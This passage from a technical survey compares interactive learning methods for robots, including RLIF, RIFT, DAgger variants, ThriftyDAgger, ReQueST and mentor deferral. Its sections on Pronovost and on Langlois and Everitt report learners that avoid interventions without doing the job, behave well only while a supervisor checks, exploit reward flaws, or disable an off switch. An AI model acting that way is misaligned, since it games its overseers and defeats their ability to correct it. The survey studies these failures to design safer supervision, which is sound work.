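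| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with interventions at random moments | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

These experts performed the task poorly but judged well when to intervene, using a separate value function that could come from a much better policy. Results got worse as Luo and colleagues made that function less accurate. On the hopping task, even random interventions led to a score of 75, so something else must explain part of the success there, perhaps the learner's initial data. With a person intervening, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

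Luo and colleagues also state a theorem that a learner which minimises interventions does at least as well as the better of two policies, the expert's own and the one behind the value function, apart from an error of δε / (1 − γ). δ is the loss that triggers an intervention, and ε is how often the learner's choices differ from those of the two policies.

As printed, the theorem doesn't follow from their intervention rule, which compares the learner's action with what the expert would have done. For example, an expert might move the cup back and forth between the lanes, while a reference policy carries it straight to the tray. A learner that copies the expert exactly is never worse than the expert, so it gets no more interventions than the reference policy would. Its return is 0 and the reference policy's is 8.1, but with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the theorem would allow a gap of at most 1.

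### Staying out of trouble without doing the job

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows the same weakness in practice. In its main example, a simulated spacecraft has to land, and a program presses an emergency stop whenever the craft descends too fast near the ground. A learner trained with RLIF learned to avoid the stop reliably by staying away from the ground.

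They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Any weighted average of two such descriptions also describes some policy, so together the descriptions form a solid with flat sides, called a polytope. The intervention rate is the sum of each share multiplied by the chance of an intervention for that combination. Such a sum is lowest at a corner of the polytope, along an edge, or across a whole flat side.

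Three policies for the cup illustrate this. Policy A carries it straight to the tray, B moves it back and forth between the lanes forever, and C drops it. If the teacher vetoes only the fall, A, B and every mixture of the two have a veto rate of zero. All of them meet the learner's goal, although their returns range from 0 to 8.1. If the teacher also vetoes "out" from the inner lane, only A meets the goal.

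Pronovost and colleagues call an intervention strategy informative if the policies that avoid interventions all earn nearly the same true return. They also prove that when several policies avoid interventions, no rule for choosing among them is right for every task, because whichever policy the rule picks, another would be better under some reward. The learner therefore needs other information to choose among them.

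Their remedy, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), takes it from a policy π₀ that the robot had before, for example one cloned from demonstrations. The learner maximises the discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

where φ is the probability of an intervention, KL measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and ω sets the price of moving. Suppose the old policy chooses "in", "ahead" and "out" in the edge lane with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher always stops "out". If this were the only decision and ω were 0.5, the new probabilities would be about 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015. The stopped action has almost disappeared, and "in" is still twice as likely as "ahead". RLIF's algorithm has no old policy in its objective and simply favours variety, so it would make "in" and "ahead" equally likely.

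Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT doesn't raise the intervention rate, and that it lowers it unless the rate was already minimal. This guarantee is narrower than "provable improvement over the prior" suggests. A separate bound on the return allows a loss of at least log |A| per step, where |A| is the number of actions. For three actions that is 1.1, so the bound is uninformative if the maximum reward per step is 1. The theory also assumes that an intervention depends only on the current state and action, and parts of it assume that some policy can avoid interventions altogether.

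In the experiments, RIFT held up well when they broke these assumptions. The table gives success rates on the landing task.

| Condition | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stop comes without delay | 62% | 99% |
| Stop comes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Program misses 80% of the moments when it should stop the craft | 31% | 99% |
| Needless stops in 80% of good flights | 47% | 92% |
| Needless stops in 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

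RIFT depends on the information in the old policy. Pronovost and colleagues trained one only on interventions, and it succeeded in almost half of its flights. As the theory predicted, RIFT didn't improve it, because a policy trained this way adds no information to the interventions.

All the experts were programs, and training took 2.5 million steps. At ten steps a second, a person would have to watch for 69 hours. Missing most of the bad moments matters less over that many steps than in an afternoon with a human teacher.

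The experts also used an emergency stop rather than a veto. The results on delay therefore have little bearing on vetoes, because a teacher who rejects a specific proposed action leaves no doubt about which action was wrong. The geometric argument applies fully to any learner that only tries to avoid vetoes. Replacement actions narrow the learner's choices in the states where the teacher intervenes, but they don't help with a robot that wastes time where the teacher doesn't object. The teacher can correct this by vetoing actions that waste time as well as dangerous ones, but that takes more work.

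### Which action gets the credit

After a veto, the robot carries out a different action from the one the learner proposed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes how this affects common learning algorithms. It extends the standard model of a decision process with a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the learner's whole policy. This function can represent a veto or the effect of a damaged motor.

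Suppose the learner uses ordinary Q-learning with the real rewards of the cup task. In the edge lane with two steps left, it proposes "out", the teacher replaces it with "in", and the cup goes on to the tray. The line of code that records the action determines what the robot learns from this step. If the algorithm credits the executed action, Q(in) approaches 8.1 and Q(out) keeps its starting value. If it credits the proposed action, Q(out) approaches 8.1 too. That value for "out" is correct while a teacher is there to replace the action, but badly wrong for a robot acting alone.

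Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with credit for executed actions converges to the policy that is best without any overrides, which is the policy the robot needs once the teacher leaves. The proof requires the robot to execute every action in every state infinitely often, and a reliable veto prevents that. Q(out) then stays at its initial value. An initial value of 0 is safe here, because "in" soon has a higher value. High initial values are often used to encourage exploration, but starting at 10 makes the robot propose "out" every time and drop the cup the first time nobody stops it.

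Other algorithms learn to take the overrides into account. Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small world where the learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either one, it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If the learner chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what the learner would do in the simulation, and aborts the run if the learner would exploit the flaw there.

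| Algorithm | What it learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Exploits the flaw in both, and the supervisor aborts the run | −3 |
| Sarsa, using the actions actually executed | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies, which keep whatever policy earns most | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 3 |

Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning that updates from the next action taken instead of the best one available. The result was the same in all 100 training runs. In another test, the last two algorithms learned to disable an off switch, but Q-learning did not. Langlois and Everitt prefer the learner that the supervisor catches every time, because its fault is easy to see.

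A learner that ignores overrides can also ignore harm to its own behavior. In a world with a bottle of whisky that made most later moves random, a Q-learning agent drank the whisky because it ignored this effect, just as it had ignored the supervisor's overrides.

HACO and RLIF deliberately penalise interventions, which rewards the learner for reducing them. The learner usually does this by behaving better, but it can also do it by hovering too high to touch the ground or by working where the teacher has a poor view. Anyone who uses such a penalty should test the robot in places the teacher could not see.

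### Keeping the guard

One way around the problem is to keep the supervision in place permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind an automatic safety filter can, in the long run, perform as well as one trained with explicit safety constraints. The result applies to the policy and filter together, and it requires a filter that never lets the robot leave the safe states. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter during and after training, because the policy learns to work with it.

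A human teacher can't stay forever, so continuing to block actions requires a blocker or another program that can take over. The Atari agents kept proposing blocked actions because they had forgotten why to avoid them, which is another reason to keep a blocker. But a blocker only prevents harmful actions, so the robot still has to know how to bring the cup back if somebody bumps the table and moves it into the edge lane.

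### Practice in getting out of trouble

Timely vetoes deprive the learner of practice in recovering from errors. Recorded demonstrations also contain few recoveries. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) counted how often robot policies recovered from their own errors without help. The best policy recovered in 30.8% of opportunities and the worst in 3.2%. ACT, another policy, recovered in 2 of 31.

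Hu and colleagues asked operators to take over when a robot was about to fail, move it back to a familiar position, and only then show it how to complete the step. The episode ended there, so that the data for later steps would come from states the robot had reached by itself. Moving the robot back undoes progress, so *Q-OIL*, which scored corrections by progress towards the goal, would have rated it poorly.

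A robot that can recover from its own failures succeeds more often because it can retry. Suppose a robot succeeds at a step 60% of the time, and a failed attempt normally ends the task. If it can return to the starting position after 80% of its failures, and has three attempts, its success rate rises to 85%, although it is no better at the step. Returning is also easier to learn than the step, because many starting positions will do, while only one result of the step counts as success.

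With five hours of such data, a two-armed robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system by another group reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, so the comparison within the same laboratory is more reliable. In that comparison, the method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations and consistently did better than HG-DAgger. People who step in to help evidently push the task forward unless someone tells them to go back first. In a simulated task, operators without that instruction recorded one frame of recovery for every three to ten frames of correction, compared with one for every one or two among operators who had it.

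Hu and colleagues also report that success rises linearly with the number of recoveries a policy makes. This evidence is weaker because the policies with more recoveries came from later rounds and had more training data of every kind.

Recovery data may also train the robot to make a mistake before repairing it, if a recording contains both. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore cuts each recording where the repair begins and at first trains only on the second part. Later it trains on the whole recording, with the actions that led to the error labeled 0 and those that repaired it labeled 1. When the robot works alone, it is always prompted for actions labeled 1. In tests that deliberately put the robot into a bad state, average success rose from 20% to 75%. Most of the data came from a simulator, where a program caused errors and a planner with full knowledge of the scene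 repaired them, producing 6,392 recoveries without a human. On real robots, people had to set up the bad states by hand and steer the robot out of them.

That work is the main obstacle. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) avoids it by adding a failure detector and a recovery mechanism to an existing policy without changing the policy itself. *Recova* (2026) trains a separate recovery policy and asks for a human demonstration only when no existing recovery fits.

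The robots in these experiments learned from errors that had already happened. A teacher with a veto can offer some of the same practice more safely by choosing which bad states to allow. The cup can recover from the edge lane but not from a fall to the floor, so the teacher can let it into the edge lane and veto only the fall. Each visit with two steps left then lowers expected return by 1.71. If the learner still moves out of the edge lane half the time and the teacher misses one in ten of those moves, the reduction is about 6.6. But the learner gets training data where it needs them. Once it moves out of the edge lane only one time in a hundred, the detour that was worth −41 without a teacher is worth about 6.3.

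## Comparison with other interactive imitation methods

A teacher who can veto actions can decide which risky states the learner may practise in. In most other interactive methods, the teacher responds only after the learner has entered such a state, sometimes within a second and sometimes only when the run is over.

The table compares SPARC with six other methods. In DAgger, the teacher labels each state the learner has visited with the right action. In HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a person watches the robot and takes the controls when it gets into trouble, while in ThriftyDAgger the robot asks for help. ReQueST shows the teacher behaviour generated in a learned simulator. Golden Handcuffs, a theoretical agent design from 2026, hands control to a trusted mentor whenever it expects low rewards.

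| Method | Who decides when the teacher acts | What the teacher sees | Can a bad action run first? | Resulting data | Teacher's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC (veto) | The teacher, in each review window | The proposed action | Only if the teacher misses it | Replacements and approvals, in some versions also refusals | Reviews every proposal |
| DAgger | The algorithm | States the learner has visited | Yes | The teacher's action in each visited state | Labels every state |
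| HG-DAgger | The teacher | The moving robot | Yes | The teacher's actions during takeovers | Watches throughout, steers now and then |
| EIL | The teacher | The moving robot | Yes | Takeovers, plus "good" and "bad" marks on the learner's own steps | As for HG-DAgger |
| ThriftyDAgger | The robot | The situation in which the robot asks | Yes, if the robot doesn't ask | The teacher's actions during takeovers | Steers on request |
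| ReQueST | The algorithm | Imagined behaviour | Only while people or robots collect data for the simulator | A model of what the teacher rewards | Explores safely, then judges clips |
| Golden Handcuffs | The agent, or chance | Everything that has happened so far | Yes, if a mentor does it first or the event is hard to describe | The agent's and mentors' experience | Acts often at first, later less |

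### DAgger and labels after the fact

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe DAgger as a loop:

1. The teacher performs the task several times, and an algorithm fits a first policy to the record.
2. The learner runs its current policy.
3. For every state along the way, the teacher names the action they would have chosen.
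4. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

In step 2, the robot can choose at random at each moment whether to execute the teacher's action or the learner's, with the probability of choosing the teacher's falling each round. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control after the first round often works best.

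Suppose the learner carrying the cup slips into the edge lane and then moves out, so the cup falls. Afterwards the teacher labels the edge-lane state "in", which gives the next policy an example of what to do there. A veto in the inner lane would have saved the cup but prevented the learner from getting this example.

The error bound uses costs instead of rewards. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is now the expected total cost over T steps. If a cloned policy disagrees with the teacher at a rate of ε in the states the teacher visits, then

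J(π_L) ≤ J(π_T) + T²ε

and in some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of T. After enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of its policies satisfies

J(π_L) ≤ J(π_T) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds, and O(1) doesn't grow with T. The number u is the most that deviating once from the teacher's choice can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. It is the largest possible loss in advantage, expressed as a cost.

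On the hundred-step table task with an error rate of 1%, the bound for cloning allows 100² × 0.01 = 100 units of extra cost, the most any policy can incur. If the teacher could undo every slip within two steps, u would be 2 and DAgger's bound would allow 2 units plus the constant. But a dropped cup may add a cost of 1 at every remaining step, so u can reach 100, which makes the bound as weak as the one for cloning. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible errors, which are the errors a veto is meant to prevent.

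The theorem also requires the number of rounds to be of the order of uT, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the teacher's share of control to shrink at least geometrically. The training loss must be bounded, at least as large as the rate of disagreement, and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally don't meet that last condition. The theorem also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number of runs, Ross and colleagues need up to the order of u²T² rounds. Even when these conditions hold, the bound covers only the finished learner, so any number of cups may break during training. The bound for vetoes covers behaviour during training, but not the learner acting alone.

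Recent evidence supports labelling the learner's own states. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), training on 26,373 labels from the teacher's runs gave 66.7% success, while training on the same number of labels on states the learner had visited gave 87.8%. More than four times as many labels from the teacher's runs raised success only to 78.8%.

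People find this kind of labelling awkward. A driver who labels while the learner steers gets no feedback, because turning the wheel doesn't affect the car. If control keeps switching at random between the driver and the learner, the driver feels a lag and tends to overcorrect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) suspect in *HG-DAgger* that this is why DAgger became unstable in the later rounds of their driving simulation, when the learner had most of the control. A program that labels states doesn't have this problem. A SPARC teacher should have less of it, because the robot carries out each replacement action and the teacher sees the result.

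### Taking the controls

HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues, gives people stretches of uninterrupted control. The learner drives a car until the person judges that it is in danger. The person then turns the wheel, brings the car back to safety and presses a button to return control. The training set contains only the original demonstrations and the person's actions during these recoveries.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car, with a safety driver always on board and parked cars that existed only in software. In the test data, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to be conclusive, but HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

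In the cup task, the teacher sees the robot enter the edge lane, takes over, and moves the cup inward. The log now contains an example of recovering from that lane, and no cup has broken. But the teacher can't safely wait to see whether the robot will come back unaided, because if the arm moves outward again, it can drop the cup before a person can react. Kelly and colleagues rule out their method for tasks in which a person can't quickly recognise danger and react.

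*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, criticizes HG-DAgger because a learner trained only on recoveries is never taught to stay out of the edge lane. This is too harsh for the method as Kelly and colleagues used it, since their training set kept 10,000 demonstrated actions that showed how to drive normally. The criticism applies more strongly when a robot starts with few demonstrations.

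Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, addressed the gap by also learning from the time when the teacher does nothing. They extended the work in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). EIL learns a cost score Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and the learner picks the action with the lowest score. Every step of a run puts a constraint on the scores, where B is a fixed threshold:

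- If the learner acted and the teacher stayed silent, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- If the learner acted shortly before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B.
- If the teacher acted during a takeover, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

Training penalises each broken constraint by the size of the violation. Suppose B is 0 and the cup starts three steps from the tray. The robot moves ahead, then out, before the teacher takes over and moves in. If only the last step before the takeover counts as bad, "ahead" must score at most 0, "out" must score above 0, and "in" must have the lowest score in the edge lane. Unlike a learner that copies only recoveries, this learner learns to stay in the inner lane.

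The designer has to guess how many steps before the takeover were bad. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps as bad, about three metres of driving, because their car planned 15 steps ahead. In the cup example, marking even two steps would label the harmless "ahead" as bad. A veto avoids the guess because it applies to one particular action.

When a person taught a model car to take a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger avoided collisions after 560 steps, 223 of them under the teacher's control. EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them under the teacher's control, although it had needed the least data in simulation, where the teacher was a program. EIL's final policy was smoother, with a jerkiness of 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the person. With a human teacher, learning from the teacher's choice not to intervene therefore led to smoother driving but not faster learning,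 and it was tested on only one turn.

Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the simulated teacher intervened. A very strict teacher took over so often that the learner did not see varied states, while a very lenient one taught it little. A teacher between these extremes gave the best results, and the same is probably true when the teacher vetoes actions.

Takeovers are still used with large pretrained robot policies. In *ALOE* (2026), a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to do something unsafe, such as dropping a phone, which ends the attempt. If the robot merely fails or runs out of time, the person afterwards resets the scene to the point of failure and demonstrates a repair.

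### A robot that calls for help

Takeovers require someone to watch the robot all the time. In robot-gated methods, the robot decides when the person should look. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) bases that decision on two estimates.

*Novelty* measures how unfamiliar a state is. The robot trains several networks on different samples of the teacher's data, and novelty is the variance of their output actions. *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task, with later success counting for less. Both are needed because a state can be familiar and still difficult, such as when a ring has to go over a peg.

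The robot asks for help when either estimate exceeds its threshold. The person then controls the robot until its proposals are close to the person's actions and the risk has fallen below a second, stricter threshold. The thresholds are calculated from a budget, so nobody has to tune them by hand. With a budget of 1%, they are the 99th percentile of the estimates in states the robot has already visited.

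After training on the ring task in simulation, ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded without human help in 73 of 100 attempts, and HG-DAgger's in 57. With either of its two estimates removed, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 49. ThriftyDAgger also received more teaching, which may explain some of its lead. It averaged 43.6 human actions per successful training episode, compared with 20.3 for HG-DAgger. When a physical robot routed a cable, the two methods received similar amounts of steering and were nearly level, with 12 successes in 15 attempts for ThriftyDAgger and 10 for HG-DAgger.

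Hoque and colleagues define the teacher's burden as

C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching, and I is the length of a takeover, all per episode and in robot steps. From the averages on the ring task, the burden is about 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger is therefore cheaper only if each switch costs more than about 38 steps. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, however, which is the main cost of HG-DAgger.

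The demand on the supervisor's attention affected results in a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average while the person played a memory game between requests for help. With HG-DAgger, they completed 5.1, although the person had no game to play and only had to monitor and correct the robots. A veto would probably do even worse with three robots, since the person would have to review every action of each one.

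Whether the robot asks for help in time depends on its estimates of novelty and risk. Suppose it was trained only on demonstrations in the inner lane and now finds the cup in the edge lane. Its networks' outputs will probably differ, and the robot will call for help. But if the networks all generalize in the same wrong way, they will all output "out" and the novelty estimate will be low. The risk estimate is no safeguard, because its training data includes no falling cups, and Hoque and colleagues trust it only near states it was trained on. The robot then doesn't ask for help, so the cup falls while the teacher is looking elsewhere.

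The budget is also a problem because a percentile fixes roughly how often the robot asks for help, however dangerous the task is. If 5% of the states on a new table are dangerous, two thresholds that each flag 1% of states can't flag all of them. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out more generally that fewer interventions may cost less but can undermine safety if the robot needed the help.

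Unnecessary requests for help waste the teacher's time. In real-robot tests in *Reward-DAgger* (2026), ThriftyDAgger and a related method often triggered requests for help during runs that were going well, especially in early rounds. Reward-DAgger instead estimates progress with a general-purpose reward model, and it rarely interrupted successful behaviour.

Better thresholds can also reduce the number of expert labels needed. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested several methods on a simulated double pendulum, starting from 1,000 expert examples. DAgger made about 15,500 expert queries in total, ThriftyDAgger about 1,840 and the paper's new method 254. But ThriftyDAgger needed only 175 queries on average to reach expert level, almost as few as the new method's 164. Most of the difference between their totals came from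 queries ThriftyDAgger made after it had learned the task.

### Judging imagined accidents

A teacher can also show a learner what is dangerous without a real robot going near the danger. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST, which first learns a simulator from recorded experience. It then generates behaviour in that simulator, and the teacher marks each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. ReQueST learns a reward model from these marks, and the trained robot plans its actions using the simulator and the reward model.

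ReQueST shows the teacher simulated clips of behaviour to which its reward models give conflicting ratings, behaviour they rate very high or very low, and behaviour unlike anything the teacher has marked. The highly rated clips expose mistakes in the reward models that the robot would otherwise exploit later. In the cup example, the teacher could mark a simulated move out of the edge lane as unsafe without the robot breaking a cup.

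In a navigation task with a trap, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the finished agent never entered the trap. Agents whose teachers judged only real runs failed 75% of the time, because those runs had rarely come near the trap. The teachers in this study were programs. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may enter unsafe states while it collects data for the simulator, though one simulator can serve many tasks.

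In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the learned simulator, and judging clips generated by the simulator took another 10 hours. A standard trial-and-error agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by the people exploring. But the ReQueST agent collected only two apples on average, compared with three for the standard agent.

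Removing the recorded falls from the simulator's data made no significant difference to the agent's safety. The judges had been told to give low scores near the edge as well as for falls, so the agent could learn to avoid falling from near misses alone. This only works where near misses are possible. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot gripping a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is almost no margin between safe and unsafe. That robot has no equivalent of the edge lane to warn it.

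### Deferring to a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an agent that recognises when it should stop acting for itself. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. An agent used to good rewards therefore has little to gain from trying something new, while under its model it could lose a great deal.

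At each step the agent computes the value it expects, scaled so that a steady reward of 1 has a value of 1. If this value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action. Suppose the agent gives probability p to a future in which every reward is −L. Its expected value is then at most

1 − (L + 1)p

which falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 199, a 1% suspicion of disaster is enough to bring in the mentor. Mentors also act at random times, so that the agent can learn from them.

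Suppose no cup has ever gone over the edge. The agent can't rule out a world in which the first fall brings terrible rewards forever, and the simpler the event is to describe, the more weight it gives to such a world. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant. They also prove that over time the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better. In contrast to the scheme in *Trial without Error*, the mentor doesn't have to recognise every catastrophic action. It is enough to know a safe one.

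The assumptions are strong:

- No mentor ever causes the event.
- The agent's model gives some weight to the true world from the start.
- The agent considers every world that a computer program could describe, which no real computer can do.
- The event has a short description.

The last assumption matters most for a robot. A program that recognises a falling cup in camera images would surely take more than 100 bits, but even 100 bits would require L to be at least 10³⁰. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on how often the agent defers for safety, but this limit grows in proportion to L. With L that large, the mentor could act at every step of any robot's working life without exceeding the limit.

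The random lessons also become rare more slowly than the phrase "vanishing frequency" suggests. With the schedule from the proof and γ = 0.99, mentors are still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion. At ten steps a second, a billion steps take more than three years. The paper reports no experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent also avoids harmless novelties. It might never find a better route to the tray if no mentor had used it.

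### When a veto is worth the wait

None of the experiments in this comparison includes a veto. Spencer and colleagues cite work in which people taught social robots by monitoring a buffer of the robots' future actions, but they did not test this method. Rahtz and colleagues cite work on blocking unsafe actions but did not use it as a baseline. The kitchen study compared SPARC only with Interactive Reinforcement Learning. Any ranking of vetoes against takeovers or later labels must therefore be based on how the methods work.

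A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let b be the chance that a proposed action is bad and K the cost of letting one happen, measured in seconds of lost time. Let w be the delay that a review adds to each action, and let q_v and q_t be the shares of bad actions that a teacher stops with a veto and with a takeover. The veto is worth its delay if

b (q_v − q_t) K > w

Suppose one proposed action in a hundred is bad, a veto stops nine in ten of these, a takeover stops half, and each review takes two seconds. The teacher then spends 500 seconds, or about eight minutes, on review for each extra accident the veto prevents. If the robot errs once in a thousand actions, this rises to 83 minutes. Saving a cup is usually not worth that much time, but keeping the robot from frightening a child or crushing someone's hand is worth far more.

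Vetoes therefore suit robots that take a few distinct actions at a slow pace and can do serious harm with just one of them, such as a tutor choosing what to say. They also suit the porcelain cup example, because the robot can announce "release" as a single action before it opens the gripper. A takeover comes too late once the gripper has opened, and a learned simulator has no near misses to show the teacher.

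Takeovers work better than vetoes for continuous movement, provided that a person can react in time and the robot can recover from most errors. A moving car can't pause for approval before each turn of the wheel, and a teacher who steers it back from the edge of the lane provides recovery data that an early veto would have kept from being collected. Where one person supervises several robots and failures do little harm, the robots can request help themselves.

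Labeling states after the robot has acted makes sense when mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator, or when the teacher is a program that can label thousands of states. It can also cover states that vetoes keep the robot from reaching. A robot that has never been allowed into the edge lane can go there in simulation, drop cups without causing damage, and have the teacher label each state afterwards.
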